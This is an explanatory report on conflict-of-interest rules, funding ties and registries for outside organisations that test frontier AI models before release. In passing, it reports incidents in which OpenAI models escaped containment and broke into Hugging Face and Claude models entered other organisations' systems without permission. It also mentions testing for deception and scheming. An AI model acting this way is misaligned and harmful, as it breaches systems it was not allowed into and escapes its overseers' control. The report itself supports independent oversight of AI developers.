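# Conflict-of-interest rules and public registries for external testers of frontier AI systems

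## Who tests frontier AI systems from outside, and where conflicts of interest arise

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The few companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, often let outside organisations (external testers) examine a new model before its release. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or designing biological weapons, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users. Some also check whether a developer follows its own safety rules.

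Customers, lawmakers and the public cannot repeat most of this work, so they have to trust the testers. That trust is hard to establish because a tester usually depends on the developer for something, such as an invitation, access to the model, free computing power or sometimes a fee. Conflict-of-interest rules forbid some of these ties or require testers to disclose them. Public registries list the people and organisations that do the work, sometimes after a check of their competence. Auditing, finance and medicine have used both for decades, and several US states began to apply them to AI in 2026.

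### Red-team tests, capability evaluations and audits

A red-team test is an attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. The name comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy, and computer security adopted it before AI did. People who red-team a language model might receive a list of things it should refuse to do, then try different prompts until it does one of them. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from a workshop on AI testing that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. If testers find nothing, the model may be safe, or they may have given up too soon. Readers of the report can seldom tell which, so a tester's willingness to keep trying matters as much as skill.

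A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Evaluators give the model questions or tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer network, and score the results. If a model proves very capable in biology or hacking, its developer may then make it refuse certain requests from the general public, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A low score can spare the developer from adding these restrictions. Capability evaluation has a different aim from red-teaming, which tries to get the model to break a rule, though CSET noted that many people use the terms interchangeably. Capability evaluators want the model's best performance and may need a version without safeguards to get it.

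An audit checks a system or organisation against stated requirements and ends in a reported conclusion. It may cover the company rather than the model. The non-profit tester METR came close to such an audit in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR read a section that Anthropic had written about its own risks alongside a draft of the company's internal review, and obtained answers to more than two dozen questions. AI has no agreed requirements comparable to accounting standards, so reviewers have to rely on their own judgement, and such work falls short of an audit in the accountant's sense.

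### The organisations that do the testing

Small research organisations, most of them non-profit, do the best-known outside testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies, among other things, whether models could automate AI research or escape human control. Apollo Research tests for deception and scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from the people in charge of it. SecureBio tests models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Transluce is a research non-profit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the testers' industry group.

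Commercial firms also test frontier AI systems. Vals AI builds tests of how well models perform in particular industries, and Accenture, the consulting company, entered the field in September 2026 through its AI business, Faculty. A developer often splits the work among several testers. In one entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a survey of outside tests, SecureBio covered biology, Pattern Labs network attacks, METR sabotage and the automation of AI research, and Apollo deceptive behaviour.

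Governments run testing institutes as well, notably the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Taxpayers fund both, so no developer can cut off their income, but they too need a developer's cooperation to get early access to a model.

The external testing sector is tiny compared with the industry it checks. The leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, CNBC (2026) reported from the group's tax filing, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. A year's contributions and six months of commitments are not directly comparable, but METR has plainly outgrown its old budget. It still employs fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding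 round.

A developer and its consultant may now provide much larger sums. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Spread evenly, that is $200 million a year each, almost three times the sum METR announced. If both companies carry out the plan, much of the sector's new capacity will be built within a commercial relationship with a developer.

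### One test, from invitation to report

SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, before its public release, and published a disclosure about the testing conditions, which NPR described. The disclosure and what other testers have revealed give a fair picture of how such testing is done.

Developers control the computers that hold their unreleased models, so outsiders can test these models only by invitation. Experts worry that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Testers who aren't chosen by the developer must wait until a model is released, when their findings can no longer delay or prevent the release. METR does its independent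 work at that stage, and in early 2025 it evaluated two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement.

The developer and the tester then agree on any fee. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units by which developers measure and bill model use. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. When a developer pays, it negotiates the fee with a tester that hopes for more work.

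The terms of access limit what a tester can find. Access ranges from sending prompts and reading replies to inspecting the model's inner workings. The developer also chooses which version to hand over, so a report may concern a model that differs somewhat from the one the public gets. The Future of Life Institute recorded a case in which the UK AI Security Institute examined an early snapshot.

Time was the main problem in the Astra test. OpenAI agreed to five business days, but under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the minimum conditions of an outside test, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately got four business days, or six calendar days. A short window makes a tester much more likely to find nothing, even if it does not by itself bias the tester in the developer's favour.

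Developers often publish outside testers' results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, with little detail about how the testers obtained them. Some testers also publish their own reports, usually after the developer has had a chance to redact them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

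Developers hold most of the bargaining power, because a tester who rejects their terms cannot test the unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". This slightly overstates their control, since SecureBio was able to disclose its four days, and METR was able to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and how much they mattered. Developers also have legitimate reasons for some limits, since certain details would help criminals or competitors.

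### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that one could reasonably expect to bias a tester's judgement, whether or not it does. An interest is a fact about the tester's position, such as a shareholding, a contract or a hoped-for job, while a bias is a distortion in the tester's conclusions. Rules deal with interests because outsiders can look them up, whereas they can hardly ever prove a bias, since nobody can read the report that the same tester would have written without the tie. Having a conflict is not wrongdoing in itself, and a good record does not remove the conflict.

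NPR quoted METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The disclosure shows that METR has an interest, but it is not evidence that METR has softened a finding.

Testers can also be biased without being dishonest. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. When honest experts could reach different conclusions, a mild wish to stay on good terms with the developer may decide which one they reach, possibly without their noticing.

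Financial auditors have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor reaches a conclusion without yielding to outside pressure. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider who knew all the auditor's ties would see no good reason to doubt that independence. A tester who owns shares in a developer but still writes a harsh, accurate report is independent in fact but not in appearance. A tester who has no visible ties but tones down a report in the private hope of a job at the developer is independent only in appearance, which is much harder to detect. Readers of a test report have little besides appearance by which to judge whether the tester was independent.

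*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of independence, under which evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests and keep their work going over time. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects it examined, evaluators who controlled the design of a test, but not the computing power, data, funding or model access behind it, never had more than partial independence. The researchers count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but a provider's free credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. By this standard, the donations METR receives strengthen its independence, while its free tokens weaken it.

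### The ties between testers and developers

The most obvious conflicts of interest are financial, and arise from fees, shares, gifts or other business between the tester and the developer. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its AI model, Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Nine months later, it chose Accenture to evaluate Claude. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict.

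On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic chose Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that they wanted no frontier developer to own or govern such an evaluator, or to have other significant business with it. They also ruled out contingent fees, which depend on what the evaluator finds. On any ordinary reading, Accenture's consulting partnership with Anthropic breaks the condition about other business. In Accenture's defence, such a large company depends less on any single client than a small tester would.

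Self-review means testing something that one helped to design, build or operate. It can arise when a tester tries to be helpful, because developers test a model, fix it and test it again. A tester that suggests a fix and then checks whether it works is assessing its own advice. Accenture has this conflict to a lesser degree, because a finding that Claude is unsafe would reflect on systems that Accenture has installed for its clients.

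Testers can have employment ties to developers through past jobs or possible future ones. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses the concern about money but not the one about personal connections.

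Social ties include friendship, family and shared convictions. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, officials in the Trump administration distrusted many safety testers for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters generally favour slower AI development. If that conviction biases a tester, it would push them towards harsher findings, so a conflict of interest can also work against the developer.

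The remaining tie is control by the developer, which can exist without payment. A developer controls a tester when it can veto a report, withdraw access or decide which employees may talk. Testers also learn less from employees who are afraid to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

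### Accreditation, certification, registration and designation

Readers of a test report also want to know whether anyone has checked the tester. People often use four terms for official recognition interchangeably, though the terms mean different things.

| Term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An authoritative body formally recognises that an organisation is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work | The United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits laboratories against an international standard for testing |
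| Certification | An outside body states that a person, product or organisation meets a standard | A certifier confirms that a company's information security meets the standard ISO/IEC 27001 |
| Registration | An official list includes a name, with or without a check of competence | California will keep a state registry of AI auditors |
| Designation | A public authority names an organisation as qualified for a particular task | A government approves an independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess AI systems |

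Only accreditation includes impartiality by definition. Registration may require only a completed form and a fee, depending on the law. The idea of independent verification organizations (IVOs) comes from Fathom, a policy non-profit that proposed its scheme in 2025. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, testers could come to rely on large developers for income and begin "rubber-stamping" the developers' work.

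### The pledges of September 2026

Few people outside the field paid attention to this until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to prepare a report on the incident; METR took no payment. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

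Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models and that outsiders must be able to verify any promise to do so. He immediately committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing access close to an employee's, who would check the company's safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. When Anthropic named Accenture six days after the essay, it conceded that the field had no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and said that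 in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

The White House followed on 29 September with a voluntary accord, signed by President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The outsider is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, an auditor could honestly approve a weak control that works as designed. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the signatories acknowledged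 that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

Since then the pledges have begun to take effect. In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, equipment and access to internal systems. By November Anthropic's chief executive had proposed a law that would cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In early December the six signatories agreed to dates, including 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor. The commitment remains voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). CNBC had already reported that the September pledges did not settle who would fund the outsiders, how much they would see, or to whom they would report.

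## Fees, gifts and shareholdings: which financial ties to forbid and which to disclose

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that for outside testers "the problem, as always, is money", and that the field needs a viable business model. Each possible source of money creates its own financial tie. Rule-makers can forbid a tie, bar people who have it from working on a particular test (recusal), limit its size, or allow it if the tester discloses it.

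Universities have long had to choose among these remedies. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, researchers disclose certain financial interests, and the university decides whether each one creates a conflict. Researchers must give up some interests but may keep others and still do the research. Disclosure has to come first, since nobody can forbid or limit a tie they don't know about. But disclosure alone is a weak remedy because it leaves the tester's incentive in place. Readers know to be careful, but they can't tell how far to discount the findings.

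### Contingent fees

Contingent fees are the easiest financial tie to justify forbidding. Suppose a developer offers a tester $200,000 for an evaluation and $100,000 more if the report supports a release on the planned date. A third of the money depends on the tester reaching that conclusion. The developer could get the same work for a flat fee of $300,000, so a ban costs an honest developer nothing. EU audit law and the international ethics code for accountants both forbid contingent fees for audits. The researchers who signed the public letter of 18 September wanted the same rule for evaluators inside AI companies.

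A developer can create the same effect without an explicit bonus. It might hold back the last instalment until it has "accepted" the report, or hint at a second contract if the first one goes smoothly. A ban therefore works best if the parties fix the fee in advance and the developer owes it on delivery, whatever the tester found. Ordinary fees need rules too, because a ban can't stop testers from hoping to be hired again.

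Bug bounties, which many software companies pay to outsiders for each security flaw they report, are also contingent fees, but they bias the tester in the opposite direction, towards exaggerating problems. They do little harm in a search for weaknesses, because the company can check each claim by reproducing the flaw. They don't suit a test that ends in an overall judgement of safety, because no one can check a judgement that way.

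### Apollo takes fees and METR refuses them

Apollo Research takes money from the developers it evaluates. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules:

1. Apollo accepts no work for which the pay depends on the outcome.
2. It accepts no miscellaneous grants or investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
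3. It recuses any individual with a financial interest in an organisation from the evaluation of that organisation.
4. It accepts no work that would result in a misrepresentation of its research or results.

An outsider with access to Apollo's contracts, accounts and staff declarations could check its compliance with the rules on pay, grants and recusal. The rule on misrepresentation is a promise about conduct, and is much harder to check. The published version, a summary of an internal policy, sets no minimum size for a financial interest, does not mention relatives, and does not cap the share of income that may come from one client.

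Apollo generally asks its clients for fair market value. It argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries, at least until other ways of paying become workable. Apollo gains from this arrangement, but the argument has merit. Free testing means that charities subsidise some of the richest companies in the world. A contract also gives the tester rights it can enforce, whereas a developer can withdraw a favour at any time. Charging the market rate also guards against overpayment, since a fee far above that rate is partly a gift. But market value is hard to establish because few developers buy this work, few organisations sell it, and the prices are mostly secret. Outsiders can therefore judge whether a fee is fair only if the parties publish it.

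In January 2026, after writing these rules, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving the charity that had housed it to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Such a company can sell shares, so the ban on investment from developers matters more than before. Apollo is also building a tool for monitoring AI systems. If a developer that Apollo evaluates bought the tool, the published rule would not cover the sales revenue, because it applies only to grants and investments.

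METR, by contrast, charged OpenAI nothing for its report on the Hugging Face incident, as its standing policy requires. Its funding comes from foundation and individual donations, along with a small contract to advise the European AI Office. METR believes independent funding is crucial to choosing its own research directions and helps keep its work accurate.

The Hugging Face report is good evidence that refusing fees removes one source of pressure on investigators but leaves others. In a footnote to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators wrote that their work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they had worried the experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction,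 though they stood by their substantive claims. OpenAI had paid no fee, so the pressure must have come from other sources, mainly the hope of being invited back.

A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* concluded that the report was not independent in any sense, because METR's future access and free tokens depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. METR's own footnote supports the core of this complaint, but the conclusion goes too far. METR published the limits of its investigation, and OpenAI twice invited the team back, the second time with fuller data after METR had noted gaps.

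METR's policy of refusing fees is still better for independence, because it removes the developer's hold over the tester's payroll. If OpenAI never invited METR again, METR would lose access but could go on paying its staff, whereas a tester that lived on OpenAI's fees might also have to lay people off. METR does have to keep its donors happy, but it has many of them, and most have no product whose release depends on the report.

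The disadvantage of donor funding is that, unlike fees, it may not grow with the amount of testing. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's part alone is a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If every leading developer needed several such teams all year round, donors would be paying indefinitely for a routine cost of the AI business. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include staff of both Apollo and METR, recommended mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and an urgent search for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. One candidate is pooled funding, in which developers pay into a common pot.

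### How much income from one developer is too much

Accountants have accepted for more than a century that companies pay their own auditors. Their rules focus on fee dependence, the risk that an auditor relies so heavily on one client's fees that it cannot afford to lose that client. The two best-known sets of thresholds for fee dependence are in the *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* and in EU Regulation 537/2014 on audits. Both are strictest for "public interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

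| Rule | Threshold | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| International code, public interest entities | More than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years in a row | The firm tells the client's board and considers a review by an outside accountant before it issues its second opinion. After five years in a row it must resign, unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to stay. |
| International code, other clients | More than 30% for five years in a row | The firm considers having an outside accountant review its work. |
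| EU law, public interest entities | More than 15% for three years in a row | The auditor discusses the threat with the client's audit committee, which considers a review by a second auditor. If the share stays above 15%, the auditor may continue for two more years at most. |

A small tester with 25 employees might get $2 million of its $5 million income (40%) from one developer, which would hardly notice the expense. If that developer left and the tester cut its costs in proportion, ten people would lose their jobs. The head of the tester would know this when deciding whether to sign a report that would delay the developer's next release.

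At 40%, the tester is over every threshold in the table. To get down to 15%, it would have to cut the developer's fees from $2 million to about $530,000 with its other income unchanged, or keep those fees and raise its other income from $3 million to about $11.3 million. It could hardly do either within a year without shrinking drastically or growing recklessly. An immediate ban would therefore remove the tester that probably knows this developer's models best.

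Under the international code's timetable for public interest entities, the tester would tell the developer's board about the dependence, consider an outside review before its second annual report, and have until the end of the fifth year to find other clients or resign. A developer can release several generations of AI models in five years, so a better rule for testers would require the outside review from the first report and allow perhaps two years to reduce the dependence. It would also require disclosure to the public, since a developer's board already knows what the company pays.

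The 15% limit on income from any one client is hard to meet in a market with so few customers. Six companies signed the White House accord. A tester that earned all its income from those six, in equal parts, would get 16.7% from each and exceed the limit with every client. In practice, a tester can stay under 15% only if it also has donors, government contracts or smaller companies as clients. A hard ceiling would therefore favour testers that sell many other services, which create conflicts too. The 15% figure makes more sense as the threshold for disclosure and outside review.

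Very large testers have the reverse problem, because a big contract can look trivial as a percentage of total income. Accenture's revenue is roughly $70 billion a year. Even if it received the whole billion dollars that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation over five years, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue over those years, but the people who evaluate Claude could depend on Anthropic for their entire budget. The international code deals with this by asking firms to consider how much of a single office's or partner's revenue comes from the client. For AI testing, it makes sense to measure this percentage for the team or business that does the tests.

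### Free credits and other gifts

For the Hugging Face investigation, METR did accept free API credits, which pay for using a model through the developer's servers. It estimated that it used about $400,000 worth during six days on OpenAI's premises, where AI agents helped it read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR disclosed this and cited its standing policy, which permits free credits.

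Free credits can be so plentiful that large-scale misuse escapes notice. METR (2026) reported in an August 2026 security notice that an attacker had stolen one of its access keys and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. METR failed to notice partly because its normal work uses so many tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* pointed out that an unnamed developer had granted the credits for free, so the figure represents their commercial value and not a direct loss to METR.

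The same distinction matters when measuring dependence. Credits probably cost a developer less than their list price, but a tester that lost them would have to pay full price to replace them, so fee-dependence calculations should use the list price. If the developer in the example above added $400,000 in credits to its $2 million in fees, its share of the tester's resources would rise from 40% to 44%. For METR, $400,000 is only about 3% of the combined value of those credits and its 2024 contributions, but that amount covers a single investigation. A published annual total for each developer would be much more informative than METR's description of its free tokens as "significant".

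Unlike cash, credits also affect the test itself, because a tester can spend them only on the donor's products. METR did most of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack. METR found that its AI analysts had much worse judgement than human researchers, and one failed to describe a plainly malicious act as malicious. METR had no specific evidence that the model had done this on purpose. With $400,000 in cash, METR might have paid to use a rival's model or hired more people, although OpenAI might have refused to let its confidential transcripts leave its premises.

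A total ban on free credits would be a mistake. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model for testing, and a charity that paid full price for each query would be giving donors' money to the company it was investigating. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, and it could in principle buy those like any other customer. A reasonable rule would allow free credits for a named test if the report states the amount, and would limit credits for general use or make the tester pay for them.

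Smaller gifts need only a simple rule. The international code and EU law both forbid auditors from accepting gifts or hospitality from a client unless the value is trivial. That allows coffee at the developer's office but not a weekend at a resort. Travel falls in between, because embedded testers have to get to the developer's offices. US rules for federally funded health research require scientists to disclose most sponsored travel connected with their work, according to Anivive's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026), a drug company's summary of those rules. It would be cleaner for testers to pay their own fares or to write travel costs into the contract at ordinary rates. Free subscriptions for a tester's staff are easy to overlook, but at $200 a month they are worth $2,400 a year to each person.

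### Grants, donors and money from rivals

A grant from a developer can be harder to see than a fee, because no invoice connects it to a particular test. The best-known case concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 to measure AI models' abilities. OpenAI had paid for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* described a contract that barred Epoch AI from revealing the funding until 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with no more than 2% for earlier models.

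OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced the score, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them. According to a post on LessWrong, most of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know that OpenAI was involved. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. The score may well have been right, but the secrecy kept readers from asking about any of this when the result came out. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu later admitted that the organization should have pushed harder for openness. A disclosure rule would have to override confidentiality clauses of this sort.

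FrontierMath also shows the risk when one competitor pays for a test that others take. OpenAI's rivals were scored on the same problems as OpenAI but had neither paid for them nor seen them in advance. A tester that has money from one developer has a reason to be lenient with that company and perhaps harsh with its rivals. Goodfire, one of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI, announced in April 2025 that Anthropic had taken part in its $50 million funding round. Nothing suggests that this has affected Goodfire's work, but readers of its findings on OpenAI should know about the investment.

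It is impossible to predict which way money from some companies would bias a tester. Google competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it, so a Google grant to a tester of Claude would come from both a rival and a shareholder. Apollo's ban on grants and investments covers rivals that Apollo also evaluates or expects to evaluate, which include most major developers. No tester should be allowed to accept investments from developers, because an investor can gain votes and a board seat. A ban on developer grants is also the cleanest rule, but a tester that cannot survive without such a grant should at least stay out of public comparisons between the donor's models and its rivals' models.

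Donors who own shares in a developer are a harder problem. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic, and METR lists the fund's recommendations among its sources of support. Dustin Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and his fortune pays for much of the work of Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker and a major donor to Epoch AI. A harsh report on Anthropic could in theory reduce the wealth of people who help to pay for such reports, and a tester could know this without the donor saying anything.

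There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is strong. Someone who gives money to find dangers in AI presumably wants to hear about them. METR also relies on many donors, and its *Why donate?* explains that gifts made through its usual donation service arrive in batches with no restrictions on their use, so a donor can't easily attach conditions to a particular test. But even without conditions, a donor can decide not to give again.

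METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI developers' employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR used to accept such donations if the employees were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. As worded on its donation page, this ban does not cover outside investors. A junior engineer with $50,000 in Anthropic shares may not donate, while an investor with a far larger stake may. The rule makes sense if the worry is that a developer could direct its staff's giving, but much less if the worry is that donors' wealth depends on the developer's success.

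Banning all donors with a stake in AI would be impractical, since almost every large fortune and foundation now has one, so disclosure with a limit fits better. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more with their dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A tester could add a column to such a list showing whether each donor has a large holding in a developer the tester evaluates. It could also apply the 15% threshold to donors, because an organisation that gets most of its money from a single foundation is dependent too. Coefficient Giving already requires staff who recommend its grants to tell it about their financial interests, families, close friends and former employers. This helps it supervise its staff but doesn't tell outsiders what its own donors hold.

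### Shares held by testers and their families

A tester who owns shares in a developer can profit from giving it a favourable report. Auditing rules usually forbid everyone on the audit team from owning shares in the client. Apollo instead lets employees keep their shares but recuses them from that company's evaluations. Recusal is less of a burden on the individual and works well in a large organisation, but in a team of ten it may remove the only person who understands a certain kind of attack. Leaders should have to sell their shares, because a chief executive who sets salaries and approves reports cannot step aside from half the organisation's work.

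Recused experts can still share some of what they know. Stanford's *APB Conflict of Interest Guidelines* (2024), which govern a university biosafety panel, stop members with a conflict from voting on a project but let them provide information if the panel asks. A recused tester could similarly explain how a developer's systems work, without scoring the results or drafting the conclusions.

Any rule must also set a threshold below which a holding doesn't matter. According to Anivive's summary of the US health-research rules, a scientist has a significant interest in a listed company if their shares in it and its payments to them over the past year together exceed $5,000. A $2,000 consulting fee and $3,500 in shares would therefore count. For an unlisted company, any shares count. This distinction makes sense for AI, because shares in an unlisted developer have no daily price and can multiply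 in value within a year.

Former employees often hold equity that they cannot sell. Shares an employee has not yet earned usually lapse when the person leaves, but many technology companies grant stock units that vest only once the employee has worked for a certain time and the company has been sold or listed. A former employee who has met the first condition may keep the units for years without owning any shares to sell, so telling them to sell is pointless. They still have a strong interest in the developer's success, because the units may become worth a fortune or nothing, depending partly on whether the developer goes public in good condition.

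These holdings can also give the developer power over the tester. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of former employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Testers who hold shares they cannot sell should be recused from any test of that developer and required to sell as soon as they can. To test the developer sooner, they would have to give up the shares altogether. A blind trust, in which a manager runs the investments without telling the owner, would not help here because the owner would still know what it held.

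A broad index fund, by contrast, creates little conflict of interest. A tester with $100,000 in a fund that has 6% of its holdings in Google's parent company indirectly owns $6,000 of it. If a bad report on a Google model cut the share price by 2%, the tester would lose $120. Few people would falsify a report for that, and requiring recusal would disqualify nearly everyone with a pension. EU audit law exempts diversified funds, and the US health-research rules exempt funds whose investments the scientist doesn't control. Organisations still need to explain the exemption clearly to their staff. ETR's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025), which applies the US rules at a health-education non-profit, lists mutual funds and retirement funds among equity interests in its general definition, so a reader who stopped there might declare an ordinary pension. The exemption should not cover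 a fund that holds only a few AI companies, because a single test could change its value.

Most rules treat a spouse's shares as the tester's own, since a couple usually shares the benefit. The US health-research rules count the holdings of spouses and dependent children, and ETR's policy adds domestic partners. The international code for accountants applies its strict ban to a similar group and leaves parents, siblings and adult children to case-by-case judgement. If a tester's husband receives Anthropic shares as part of his pay for working there, the couple cannot reasonably give them up, so the tester should stay off every evaluation of Anthropic.

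It is less clear what should happen when the same tester evaluates OpenAI. A damaging report on a rival could raise the value of the husband's shares, but the field has so few developers that recusal from every rival would end the tester's career. Disclosure and a second reviewer with no such tie would be a fair compromise. Only the tester's employer needs to know the company's name and the shares' approximate value. Readers need to know only that one member of the team has a close relative with a financial interest in a competitor.

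## Who chooses and pays the tester

Limits on fees, gifts and shares don't change the fact that a developer usually picks its own tester and can pick a different one next time. Critics argue that this makes testers lenient even if everyone involved means well. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. A developer prefers a favourable report, because a bad one can delay a release or lead to new restrictions on the model.
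2. The developer decides who tests its next model.
3. The tester wants that work, or similar work from other developers.
4. Developers can find out which testers are strict, and can turn to someone else.
5. A tester that gives a model an undeserved pass is unlikely to suffer much for it.

If all of this is true, strict testers lose work and lenient ones grow, even if no tester deliberately chooses to be lenient.

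Developers can't easily replace a strict tester, however, when so few organisations can do the work, although they can give it a narrower task or less time. They also don't always prefer favourable results. A company that hears about a flaw before release can fix it cheaply, so it has good reason to want testers to find flaws that would drive away customers. It has less reason to want findings about harm that would fall mainly on other people, such as help with a biological weapon. The argument that developers will favour lenient testers is therefore strongest for tests of rare, catastrophic harms, which are the main subject of frontier testing.

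### When leniency pays

A small model makes the argument exact. Let V be the profit that a tester expects from a developer's future business, and d the amount by which a harsh report raises the chance of losing that business. Let P be what the tester would lose in fines, clients or licences if someone exposed an undeserved pass, and q the chance of exposure. Leniency pays when:

d × V > q × P

Suppose a contract earns the tester $500,000 a year in profit and should last four more years, so its remaining value, V, is $2 million. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. This increase, d, is 40 percentage points, so the expected loss is $800,000. Being exposed for leniency would cost the tester $6 million, but the chance of exposure is only 5%, so the expected penalty is $300,000. The tester's expected gain from leniency is therefore $500,000.

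If an outside body chose the tester without considering whether past reports had pleased the developer, the tester would no longer lose work over a harsh report, and d would fall to zero. Independent re-checks would instead raise q, to an assumed 20% in the table.

| Who chooses the tester | Chance of exposure | Expected loss from a harsh report | Expected penalty for a lenient report | What pays |
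|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5% | $800,000 | $300,000 | Leniency |
| Developer | 20% | $800,000 | $1.2 million | Honesty |
| Outside body | 5% | $0 | $300,000 | Honesty |
| Outside body | 20% | $0 | $1.2 million | Honesty |

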